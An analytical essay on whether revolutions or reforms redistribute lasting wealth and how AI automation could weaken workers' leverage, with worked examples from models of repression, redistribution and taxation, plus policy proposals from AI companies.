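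Revolutionaries with their own army or militia were much harder to remove. Counterrevolutions overturned 5 of the 63 new governments that had such a force (8%) and 17 of the 60 that did not (28%). Counterrevolutionaries challenged violent revolutions about as often as peaceful ones but failed more often. Clarke estimates that their attempts had almost a 50% chance of success after a nonviolent revolution and about a 10% chance after a very violent one.

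Of Cuba's revolutions in 1933 and 1959, only the second replaced the old army. In 1933, strikes and protests brought down President Gerardo Machado after part of his army changed sides. The new government had no soldiers of its own, and Fulgencio Batista, the army's new chief, overthrew it after about a hundred days. Fidel Castro's rebels overthrew Batista in 1959, dismantled his army and built a much larger one. When 1,400 American-trained exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Castro's forces defeated them in less than three days.

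Clarke cautions that whatever makes a revolution violent might also affect its survival, and his sample is small. Foreign support also affects whether a revolution lasts. Two of the violent revolutions on his list of reversals fell because of foreign invasions, by Russia in Chechnya and by the United States in Afghanistan.

Killian Clarke's *Return of Tyranny* (2025) groups revolutions by their aims. He told Democracy Paradox that counterrevolutions reversed about 30% of democratic revolutions but less than 10% of leftist or ethnonationalist ones (*Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies*, 2025). Leftist revolutionaries were also more likely to be armed, so it is hard to separate the effect of their aims from that of their weapons.

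Clarke argues that an unarmed movement can protect itself by holding its coalition together and keeping its ability to bring crowds back onto the streets. Egypt's first elected president, Mohamed Morsi, instead shut out the secular groups that had helped to overthrow the dictatorship in 2011. Many of those groups supported the army when it removed him in 2013.

### Why violent revolutions produce lasting dictatorships

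Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, define revolution much more strictly. They count only violent revolutions from below in which the old state collapsed and the new rulers tried to transform society, and find just twenty since 1900. Of the regimes these revolutions created, 71% survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other dictatorships.

In their account, the regimes become strong by surviving the conflicts they provoke. Revolutionaries seize property and attack powerful groups, which led to civil war or invasion in 17 of the 20 cases. Some regimes fell early as a result, including Hungary's in 1919. In the rest, the danger kept the leaders united, gave them a loyal army and let them destroy rival centres of power, such as independent parties and landowners. Revolutionaries who compromise to avoid a war tend to build weaker regimes.

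This theory helps explain why large estates rarely returned while such regimes lasted, but it also explains why ordinary people had so little protection from their rulers. All twenty regimes began as dictatorships. The theory may also overstate what violence achieves, because the twenty exclude armed movements that lost their wars and so never founded a regime.

Equality may not last even when the revolutionary regime does, as in China. Redistribution can also outlast the revolutionaries. Bolivia's revolutionary government began a large land reform in 1953 and fell to a coup in 1964, but the generals let most peasants keep their land.

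### Separating the method from the aim

Clarke's finding seems to conflict with the best-known research on protest because the two measure different outcomes. Clarke asks whether a successful revolution survived, while Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, asked whether a campaign achieved its stated goal. They found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. In an earlier article, they put the success rates at 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones.

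If 53% of nonviolent campaigns win and 28% of the winners are later overturned, about 38% achieve a lasting victory. For violent campaigns, 26% win and 8% of those are overturned, which leaves about 24%. These results are only illustrative because the datasets cover different events, but they suggest that nonviolence could still be the better choice for a movement that wants to replace a regime.

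Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions peaked at 65% in the 1990s and had been below 34% since 2010, while the rate for violent ones had dropped to 8%. At those rates, by the same calculation, about 24% of nonviolent campaigns and 7% of violent ones would win lasting victories.

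Researchers now dispute the size of the nonviolent advantage. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results and that others changed under reasonable alternative assumptions. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for a substantial advantage, though they do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and defended their conclusion in an August working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. If nonviolent and armed movements won equally often, Clarke's figures would favour the armed ones.

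Missing cases could also distort the comparison. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, discusses how researchers may overlook some campaigns. For example, a peaceful movement that police crush in its first week may leave little trace. If researchers missed 50 failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they recorded, the true success rate would be 35%, not 53%. It would fall to 26%, the rate recorded for violent campaigns, if they missed about 104 failures for every 100 recorded.

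Even a perfect count of successful campaigns would be weak evidence about inequality. According to *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, the campaigns in this research sought to change a regime, secede or end an occupation, none of which requires a transfer of property. In the Philippines in 1986, peaceful crowds drove out the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, but the great landowning families kept much of their land and power. Eastern Europe's mostly peaceful revolutions of 1989 did change the property system, but toward private ownership and greater inequality.

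Portugal is a rare case of a mostly peaceful revolution that took property from the rich. Army officers overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974 with very little bloodshed. Over the next two years the government nationalised the banks and many large companies, and farm workers occupied more than a million hectares of large estates. Elected governments later returned most of the land and sold most of the companies. This reversal would not count as a counterrevolution in Clarke's data because it was lawful.

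### Comparing revolution with reform

Revolutions tend to happen where reform has failed, so simply comparing the results of the two is misleading. Like most scholars, Levitsky and Way treat a weak state as a necessary condition for revolution, but peaceful redistribution needs a state that can collect taxes and enforce its laws. A comparison between Russia and Sweden therefore reflects differences between their states as much as differences between revolution and reform. Russia's Provisional Government of 1917 promised to settle the land question lawfully, through an elected assembly, but peasants seized the estates before the assembly met.

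Revolution and gradual reform also affect each other. If fear of the Bolsheviks helped Norwegian workers win the eight-hour day, the Russian Revolution deserves some credit for a reform in a country that had no revolution. The comparison also depends on when outcomes are measured. Measuring living standards too early would capture the temporary fall known as the valley of transition, and measuring inequality only at its lowest point would miss the later rise in Russia, China and Cuba.

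A fairer comparison would match places that started out alike and follow the same kind of property for the same number of years. China and Taiwan come fairly close, because rival sides in the same civil war carried out land reforms there at about the same time. China redistributed over 40% of its farmland, a larger share than Taiwan did, but most Chinese farmers had lost their plots to collectives by the end of 1956, while Taiwanese farmers kept theirs. On this evidence, Taiwan's reform lasted longer and led to far fewer deaths, but few reformers are as strong, or as independent of landlords, as Taiwan's rulers were.

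The comparison should also include the violence of the old order. Guatemala's lawful land reform ended in a coup, followed by a long civil war. Where an elite blocks every reform and still commands the army, the realistic alternative to revolution may be decades of repression rather than a Swedish-style welfare state. To judge whether revolution or repression would be worse, researchers would need to count failed revolutions as well as successful ones, along with the deaths and poverty in countries that had neither revolution nor reform.

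## How would automation change the bargain between workers and owners?

Elites have often made concessions because they needed people to work in their factories or fight in their armies. German employers accepted the eight-hour day in 1918, when they needed the unions' help, and many went back to longer hours once the unions were weak. If AI could do most of the factory work and fighting, owners might have little reason to bargain with workers.

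### The transition paradox

In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri considers a world in which AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. It is fairly easy to think of ways for people to live without wages. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing companies and property to fund a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Sterri thinks the hard question is how to get governments to adopt such a policy.

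In Sterri's account, ordinary people won welfare states and shorter working hours through long struggles. Workers could stop production by striking, elites feared revolution, and policies that kept unemployment low gave workers more bargaining power. Sterri therefore describes a "transition paradox" in which the more workers AI replaces, the less power they have to win the institutions they then need.

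Governments could also run short of money, because they rely heavily on taxing wages and consumption. For example, a government that taxes wages of 60 at 30% and capital income of 40 at 15% collects 24. If wages fall to 20 and capital income rises to 80, the same rates raise only 18, just as more people need help. A higher tax on capital would fill the gap, but Sterri doubts that weakened workers could win one, since governments taxed capital lightly even when unions were strong.

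The psychologist Steven Pinker is more optimistic because countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they grow richer, which he attributes to voters wanting more of them. Sterri replies that people who have lost their jobs may not unite behind a basic income, and may blame immigrants or foreign powers instead. Votes might also stop protecting people whom the country no longer needs as workers or soldiers.

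Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they cannot strike but have defended their benefits effectively at elections in many democracies. However, they earned those benefits while working, and they live in countries that still depend on workers. Their success suggests that people without jobs can use the vote well, but we can't infer from it whether they could keep the vote if an elite tried to take it away.

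### A model of automation and revolt

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) starts from a different worry, that automation will make workers more likely to revolt. In its model, production consists of many tasks, and either a worker or a unit of capital, such as a robot, can do each one. Owners hold K units of capital, and there are L workers. Firms automate tasks until capital costs as much as labour. At that point, capital does a share K/(K + L) of the tasks, owners receive an income of K, and workers receive L in total.

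When capital (K) and labor (L) are both 10, firms automate half the tasks and owners get half the income. If K doubles to 20, firms automate two thirds of the tasks and the owners' income doubles, while each worker's wage stays at 1.

Some workers then get a chance to revolt. The revolt succeeds if a large enough share of them join, but nobody knows exactly how large that share must be. Each worker has slightly different information about the strength of the regime and must guess what the others will do. A worker who stays home receives the wage w, while one who joins gives it up and receives a benefit b if the revolt succeeds. Joining may also have direct downsides, such as the risk of injury, which are set to zero here.

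A worker should join the revolt if its chance of success is above w/b. Workers who think the regime is weak enough will join, and the worker at the threshold is exactly undecided. That worker considers every turnout from nobody to everybody equally likely, so if the revolt needs a share x of workers to join, they put its chance of success at 1 − x. They are undecided when 1 − x equals w/b, so the revolt succeeds whenever the share it needs is below 1 − w/b. If all values of x are equally likely, the regime survives with probability w/b.

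Acemoglu and colleagues set b equal to β times the capital income per worker, where β measures how strongly the owners' wealth tempts workers to revolt. If the state does nothing, capital income per worker is K/L and the wage is 1, so the regime survives with probability

L/(βK).

With β at 3.25 and L at 10, this is 31% when K is 10 and 15% when K is 20. These inputs are illustrative. Most come from one of the paper's figures, and none describes a real country.

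Doubling the capital doubles what owners have but halves their chance of keeping it, so their expected income is L/β, about 3.1, however much capital they own. Each firm keeps automating anyway, because one firm's decision has almost no effect on the risk of revolt.

### Three ways for owners to respond

Owners would therefore do better if they acted together. Acemoglu and colleagues introduce a "capitalist state" whose only aim is to maximise the owners' expected income. It can limit automation, redistribute or use repression.

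If a state cares only about owners and its only policy tool is limiting automation, it chooses the level of automation that maximises wages. Any rise in capital income increases the reward for revolt in the same proportion, so the owners' expected income depends only on the wage bill. Rulers have sometimes held back machines for a similar reason. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly refused a device for moving heavy columns because he wanted to keep feeding the labourers, and Elizabeth I objected that a new knitting machine would put her subjects out of work.

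The state redistributes by taxing all income at the same rate and spending the money on public services, which workers lose if they revolt. Each unit of spending is worth α units of income to workers. Repression, the alternative, costs the owners a fraction R of total output and lowers the chance of a successful revolt to χ, regardless of what workers earn.

Suppose that α is 4, χ is 0.05 and R is 0.65. When automation is almost complete, nearly all income goes to capital. Out of every 100 units of output, owners could do one of the following:

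- Pay a tax of 50 and keep 50. The regime survives with probability 4 × 0.5/3.25, or 62%, so they can expect 30.8. A tax of 40 or 60 would leave them with an expected 29.5.
- Pay 65 for repression and keep 35. The regime survives with probability 95%, so they can expect 33.3.

They choose repression. If it cost 70% of output, they could expect only 28.5 from it and would choose redistribution. In general, repression wins in the long run if

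β > α / (4(1 − χ)(1 − R)).

β is 3.25, which falls between the right side's values of 3.01 when R is 0.65 and 3.51 when R is 0.70. A five-percentage-point difference in the cost of repression therefore determines whether this society ends up with public services or a police state.

The same state would choose differently when capital is scarcer. The table compares its options at three amounts of capital, with R at 0.65. The comparison assumes that tasks are fairly hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.8) and that the state also sets automation at the level that suits each policy.

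| Capital, K | Tax rate the owners prefer | Chance the regime survives with redistribution | Owners' expected income with redistribution | Owners' expected income with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 79% | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| 145 | 49% | 67% | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 300 | 49% | 64% | 96.3 | 100.1 |

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the change happens because more automation requires more redistribution, while repression still costs the same fraction of output. In this example, however, the tax hardly rises. Redistribution mainly becomes less effective, because the owners' growing wealth makes revolt more tempting and the services no longer make up for it.

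Repression also leads to more automation. A state that does not fear revolt has no reason to protect wages, and pushes automation past the point that maximises output. Owners then receive a larger share of a smaller output. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call automation and repression complements, meaning each makes the other more attractive. They find this still holds if firms can also invent new tasks for workers.

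In this example, owners switch to repression very late, at a K of 145. They would then receive about 94% of all income without state intervention, while their share in rich countries today is closer to 40%. Repression also makes the country poorer in the long run. If owners reinvest 40% of their income and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, capital eventually grows by 10% a year under redistribution and 4% under repression. Owners still choose repression because it makes them more likely to keep what they have.

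### Why owners might support a coup

In the paper's next case, the society starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority, and they set taxes at the highest rate the government can collect. Nobody revolts, so owners can count on keeping whatever the tax leaves them. They could instead overthrow the government and set up a repressive state, at the same cost R and with the same risk χ as before.

When automation is almost complete, a coup leaves owners with an expected (1 − χ)(1 − R) of output, or 33% if repression costs 65% of output. They therefore prefer a coup if democracy taxes them at more than 67%. That threshold falls as capital accumulates, because capital earns a larger share of output and repression takes up less of the owners' income. The fall is modest here, from about 73% when K is 10 to 67% in the long run. The cost of repression affects the threshold much more. If repression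 cost 30% of output, owners would eventually support a coup against any tax above 34%.

This part of the model probably overstates the danger from voters, since majorities rarely tax the rich as heavily as they could. It also assumes that owners can carry out a coup whenever they are willing to pay for it. Real coups need soldiers, and most coups that ended democracies in recent decades had little to do with redistribution. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that lobbying and campaign money could also prevent a coup by reducing how much owners lose under democracy.

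### How much depends on the assumptions

No real government serves only the owners of capital. Even dictators need support from officials and soldiers, who may want higher taxes on the rich to pay their own salaries. The capitalist state also has fewer options than the elite in the earlier Acemoglu-Robinson model, because it can provide workers with services but cannot give them power, as that elite could by extending the vote.

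The model's most important assumption is that the cost of repression is fixed. If workers become angrier as inequality grows, the state may need more police to control them. A rise in the cost from 65% to 70% of output would reverse the long-run result. The state in the model also has no reason to combine repression with redistribution, because repression works equally well however workers are treated. Bismarck combined them, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that Brazil did too during land protests in the 1990s. If public services make repression easier, owners might keep paying for both.

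The model also assumes that workers revolt because of the gap between their income and the owners'. When K doubles from 10 to 20, no worker loses a job or takes a pay cut, yet the regime's chance of survival halves. That chance would stay at 31% if the benefit of a successful revolt did not grow with the owners' wealth.

Evidence from the Swing riots suggests that workers' losses matter as well. Threshing machines caused much less unrest near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. A government that protected people's incomes during automation might therefore face less danger than the model implies, even if owners became much richer.

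Some choices in the example favour redistribution. With α set at 4, workers value public services at four times their cost, while a cash payment would be worth only what it cost. The example also assumes that repression takes 65% of output, which is extremely expensive. But Acemoglu and colleagues exclude cases where redistribution could completely remove the threat of revolt. This rules out any K below about 23 in the example, and any β below 2 in the long run. With β at 1, a 25% tax would make the regime completely safe from revolt when automation is almost complete, and owners would choose repression only if it cost less than about 21% of output.

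### More reason to revolt, but less power

Sterri expects automation to weaken workers, while in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues it makes a successful revolt more likely. Both can be right, because the model describes workers' reasons to revolt and Sterri is concerned with their means. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the workers who could revolt are only a small part of the workforce, so production continues almost as normal without them. Strikes therefore give workers no leverage in the model at any level of automation, so they lose none when machines replace them.

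The model also assumes that automation does not make the regime stronger. Suppose that, by the time K reached 20, AI had given the regime a 50% chance of surviving even if every potential rebel joined. Its overall chance of survival would then be 58% instead of 15%. That is also higher than the 31% when K was 10, so as K rose, workers would have more reason to revolt but less chance of winning.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that throughout history the rich have needed other people's labour and skills, which gave them a reason to support schools and public health and to cooperate with workers. Even feudal lords needed others to grow their food. If AI and robots did this work, the elite would lose nothing when workers were ill, uneducated or on strike. Carvalho presents this scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

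Carvalho also thinks people may become less willing to protest. Governments could use AI to find and silence critics, and people might withdraw into virtual worlds made to suit them. He expects elites who face little threat of protest to see no reason to fund a basic income, and perhaps to dismantle public education and pensions. This could happen even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because it depends on whether owners need workers, not on how many owners there are.

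In the Acemoglu-Gitmez-Shadmehr model, owners facing a serious threat prefer to pay higher taxes as automation spreads, until repression becomes the better choice. Sterri and Carvalho instead expect workers to get less as soon as owners stop needing them. Falling benefits in highly automated economies would support Sterri and Carvalho only if workers had remained too weak to threaten the government, because an owner-run state that had switched to repression would also stop paying for public services.

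Carvalho's argument is weaker where elites still depend on one another. A government that needs votes, or a politician who needs allies against a rival, may support transfers even if no company needs workers. His claim that elites would have no material interest in other people's welfare therefore assumes that competitive elections no longer constrain them.

### AI and the cost of repression

Acemoglu and colleagues leave AI's effect on repression out of their equations, but note that better surveillance could reduce R, the cost of repression. Under the values above, if repression cost less than about 47% of output, owners would in the long run prefer it to redistribution under every threat the model covers. Owners who redistribute keep only half their income and still face some risk of revolt, so they would rather repress if their expected income after doing so were at least half.

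Even heavily armed states spend far less than 47% of national income on soldiers and police, so something other than cost must restrain governments from repression. The most obvious candidate is that soldiers and police may refuse to attack their fellow citizens. The Russian and German revolutions of 1917 and 1918 succeeded largely because of such refusals. AI could therefore matter more by reducing the number of people who have to obey than by saving money.

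Carvalho cites studies by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped to suppress further unrest. China has also exported the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. The studies are good evidence that AI can help a state control protest, but weaker evidence that a state could hold down a whole population without human police, because these governments still rely on police to make arrests.

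Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, explain why monitoring may become much cheaper. People usually look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could watch every camera continuously. Governments could then punish minor offences they now overlook. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do without being caught. A government that enforced every law on protest or assembly as strictly would need few new powers to restrict protest.

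Bullock and colleagues consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds people at all kinds of decision-making. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could make the state too strong or too weak. It could weaken the state if people and companies used AI to create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow, or if billions of AI agents acting for their users produced more activity than a government could track.

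A state that cannot determine who owns what cannot tax the owners, so workers might lose redistribution even if the government wanted to provide it. Owners would also be less secure, because the same state would struggle to protect their property. The models of repression and redistribution both assume a state that can carry out its decisions, so neither describes this outcome.

Factories may have helped balance power between workers and owners. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Van Noort, who argued that manufacturing employment makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. This supports Sterri's view that workers' power came partly from the kind of work they did. If so, workers could lose some of that power even when automation leaves them with other jobs.

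### Do owners need customers?

Owners might still support redistribution because they need people to buy their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this possibility in a model where a few owners of advanced technology, called oligarchs, control policy. Each oligarch makes one product, and consumers buy products in order, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. AI replaces all skilled workers, which cuts the oligarchs' costs but also eliminates the middle class that bought the less basic products.

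Suppose every worker is left with an income of 10, each product sells for 1, and each costs 0.5 to make. Workers can afford the ten most basic products. If the government taxes profits at one third and shares out the money, each worker receives 2 and can buy twelve. The makers of the eleventh and twelfth products used to sell nothing and now earn 0.33 per customer after tax. The makers of the first ten sell no more than before, and their profit per customer falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

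Only owners who sell goods beyond basic necessities therefore favour a basic income. If one owner had the final say, as the median voter does in Meltzer and Richard's model, the result would depend on what that owner sold. The maker of the twelfth product would choose the tax of one third. If the government could not collect that much, the same owner would prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers kept their jobs and could go on buying.

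Saint-Paul finds that when owners compete to lobby over the tax rate, it instead falls to zero. In the example, the tax costs the ten makers of necessities a total of 1.67 per worker and brings the other two only 0.67. The ten can therefore offer politicians more to abolish the tax than the two can offer to keep it. If makers of necessities expect popular pressure to force high taxes after AI arrives, they may try to block AI.

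Saint-Paul assumes workers can neither vote nor revolt, so he asks only whether the owners' own interests would lead them to share. He concludes that some owners would want to but might be outbid. Business support is therefore a weak foundation for a basic income, though it could help a government already facing pressure from voters. The division among owners also shows why treating them as a single group, as the capitalist state does, can be misleading.

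Even this limited reason to share holds only if owners earn their living by selling to ordinary people. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays for its food, clothes and servants out of the profits. With sufficiently advanced AI, the family could use the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. The family would no longer need customers or employees, and the government would have no sales, wages or profits to tax.

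## Should redistribution be settled before AI replaces workers, or after?

If automation weakens workers' bargaining position, as Sterri's transition paradox implies, they should negotiate redistribution while owners still need their labor. But nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, so an early settlement may not fit the economy that develops.

### The case for settling early

Workers can still stop most production by striking. Powell's model implies that if they expect to lose that power quickly, they have a reason to fight now. It also implies that an early settlement they could rely on would remove that reason.

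Delay also lets fortunes grow. Suppose the largest fortunes start at 100 and grow 4% a year relative to national income. They reach 148 after ten years and 219 after twenty. To bring them back to 100, a government would have to take 48 after ten years but 119 after twenty.

Some measures need time to work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, recommends in its Economic Policy Framework (2026) that the United States give people investment accounts before job losses become visible. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 invested today would be worth about $1,280 after five years and $2,650 after twenty. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

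A tax on AI profits may also raise too little at first. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which a single company produces AI. As AI improves, wages fall for workers it can replace, while the wages of the engineers who build it grow faster than the economy. Early on, the replaceable workers' losses grow faster than the company's profits. If those workers lose 10 and the profit is 6, for example, even a 100% profits tax leaves them 4 short. If they later lose 25 and the profit has grown to 60, a 42% tax is enough to cover their losses.

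Jackson and Kanik would fill the early gap by taxing the engineers. If the tax is meant only to restore what replaced workers used to consume, its rate rises at first and later falls, because the economy grows while the target stays fixed. If everyone is to gain equally from AI, the rate has to keep rising. A government that settles redistribution early therefore has to choose the tax's aim as well as whom to tax.

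### A simulation of delay

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, tested the effect of delay in a computer model with many households, a company sector, a government and the rest of the world. In the model, households earn different returns on their wealth, and those that do well one year tend to do well the next, so wealth becomes concentrated. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income barely changes it.

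Wossnig then introduced the same tax at progressively later dates. Longer delays left the economy more unequal at the end, and the harm from waiting grew faster than the delay itself. Wealth also became concentrated more quickly when automation went further, which would leave less time to act before the harm became large. Wossnig gives no figure for the harm caused by delay, and two of the charts in this part of the paper come from earlier runs of the model.

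Some of this result may come from the design of the test, because a tax introduced late has less time to work before the simulation ends. Suppose a simulation lasts 50 years and the tax lowers the Gini from 0.63 toward 0.15, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The Gini ends at 0.15 if the tax starts immediately, 0.17 if it starts after twenty years, and 0.32 if it starts after forty. The second twenty years of delay raise the final Gini far more than the first, even though waiting never makes wealth harder to tax in this example. A better test would measure inequality the same number of years after each tax began.

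The model also leaves out politics. In it, the government can impose and collect the tax whenever it likes, so the simulation cannot show whether richer owners would be better able to block it. Automation follows a fixed schedule, the economy never falls into recession, and nobody moves money in anticipation of a tax. Waiting would do more harm than the model implies if wealth buys political influence, but acting early would achieve less if an early announcement gives owners time to hide their assets.

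Wossnig adds that a wealth tax works only where the owners of AI live. A country that imports AI, such as Britain, pays licence fees to foreign companies. In the model, these fees are about an eighth of national output. The foreign owners eventually own about 70% of Britain's capital if they reinvest all of that money there, and none if they take it all home. Britain cannot tax the wealth of people in California, so it would need a levy on the revenue that AI companies earn in Britain.

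### The case for waiting

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Free Systems, argues, mainly from history, that AI companies cannot design a lasting settlement in advance. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers drew up the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from rivals with more radical plans, and Britain built its welfare state after mass mobilisation for war. The essay also argues that people who have not yet lost anything have not decided what they want, so they would treat a company's plan as an opening offer and ask for more.

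Bismarck's social insurance has lasted even though he designed it from above, but he was responding to an existing socialist movement. The harder problem is that workers already weakened by AI might never win a bargain like the New Deal, whose supporters had votes and could stop production.

Uncertainty is a stronger reason to wait. The essay cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists expected unemployment to stay around 5%, and to reach only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. If those forecasts are right, a government that imposed heavy taxes to prepare for mass unemployment would damage investment needlessly.

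The essay predicts a popular backlash, with voters demanding punitive policies, if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. The threshold is based on an estimate that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the 2024 result. The essay calls the threshold arbitrary and notes that the estimate comes from ordinary downturns, when output and jobs fall together. American unemployment rose by more than two points between 2000 and 2003 without any revolt against technology, so the prediction depends mostly on whether people blame AI.

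Some opposition to AI has already appeared without a rise in unemployment. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported that November. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so these votes are weak evidence of anger about jobs. But they show that voters may demand restrictions on AI for reasons that unemployment figures don't measure.

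The essay recommends preparing before a crisis, because a frightened public might accept bad policies during one. It proposes that AI companies publish data on how people use their products and which jobs are disappearing, so that workers can bargain with good information. It also suggests that companies commit now to sharing profits if unemployment reaches a set level, and that researchers prepare and test other policies.

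### How fast AI and the law are moving

METR, which independently tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. Its November 2026 paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports that the length of tasks models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If that pace continued, it would grow about a hundredfold during one two-year term of the US Congress, to more than a year of full-time work.

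Redistributive laws usually take years to pass. Sweden's parliament passed a weak version of wage-earner funds eight years after the unions proposed them, and the United States needed 18 years to restore its income tax after the Supreme Court struck it down. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes policymaking as "built for a slower world". Governments can pass emergency laws within weeks, as many did during the Covid-19 pandemic, but carrying them out can take longer. Many American states ran unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems and took months to pay the emergency benefits, according to Anthropic.

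METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, so they are a poor guide to how quickly employers will replace nurses or builders. The jobs data show no sudden collapse. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

The low unemployment rate makes the labour market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, noted that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If that million had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Wages also rose more slowly than prices over the year, by 3% compared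 with 3.7%.

AI may not have caused any of this. Economists whom Carbonaro quoted pointed to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. But the figures show a flaw in any policy that takes effect only when unemployment reaches a set rate. If people who lose their jobs to AI retire early or stop looking for work, unemployment may never reach that rate.

### What AI companies have proposed

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine ideas from outside experts and sorted them by how badly AI might disrupt work. Training grants and company tax reforms were meant for almost any level of disruption. If wages and jobs fell noticeably, governments might add taxes on AI use and a programme for displaced workers. The programme would initially cost about $700 million a year, or only $700 per person if a million people lost their jobs, though its designers wanted funding to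 grow with job losses. For the most severe disruption, the ideas included public funds that own shares in AI companies. Anthropic did not adopt these ideas as its own policy, but said that taxes on AI deserved serious study even though it would have to pay them.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 links its recommendations to unemployment of about 5% and 10%, with a further stage for more severe disruption. At 5%, Anthropic would expand the investment accounts, partly by adding shares in AI companies. At 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and back rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided the rules applied to every company. It also warns that subsidies for keeping people in their jobs could become harmful if most work disappeared, because they tie income more closely to employment.

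OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The Decoder reported that they include a public wealth fund, trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay and higher capital gains taxes on top earners. OpenAI also proposed safety-net programmes that respond quickly to upheaval, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the proposals as cover for "regulatory nihilism", a way of avoiding stricter rules.

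The companies' motives matter less than whether anyone could hold them to these plans. A company gives up nothing by proposing a tax, and it can oppose the same tax later if a government tries to pass it. If it transferred shares to a public fund now, it could not easily take them back.

### Which instruments would outlast workers' leverage?

An early settlement helps only if it survives after workers become weaker. German employers abandoned the eight-hour day within about five years, once the unions could no longer defend it. The table compares five instruments by how a later government could undo them and who would probably oppose them at the start.

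| Instrument | How a later government could undo it | Likely opponents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly transfers | Let the payment fall behind incomes | Whoever pays the tax |
| Taxes that start at a set unemployment rate or labour share | Change the threshold, or repeal the tax when it starts | Few people until the tax is about to start |
| Public wealth fund | Spend the capital or cut the dividend | Owners who fear state control of companies |
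| Shares owned by every citizen | Take shares from millions of people, or let them sell | Existing shareholders, whose stakes would shrink |
| Slower automation | Stop enforcing the limits | AI companies and employers that want to automate |

Yearly transfers are the easiest to erode. Suppose a basic income starts at 20% of the average income and rises only with prices. If real incomes grow by 5% a year, the payment will fall to 10% of the average after 14 years, without anyone voting to cut it. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) suggest linking the payment to income from capital, but expect capital owners to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

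A tax that starts automatically when unemployment reaches a threshold is easier to pass than one that starts at once, because owners may never have to pay it. If the tax would cost them 30 and they see a one-in-five chance that it will start, they expect to lose only 6, so they have much less reason to fight it. But as unemployment nears the threshold, their expected loss rises toward the full 30, so they will fight the tax hardest at the time when workers have the least power to defend it. While they still have the votes, workers could reduce this risk by requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal. Outgoing elites have often written this kind of protection for themselves.

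A threshold based on labour's share of national income would reflect falling wages and people leaving the workforce, which an unemployment rate can miss. However, statisticians often revise the labour share, and it depends on how they divide self-employed income between work and capital. A tax that rose gradually as the labour share fell would give owners less reason to fight over any single number.

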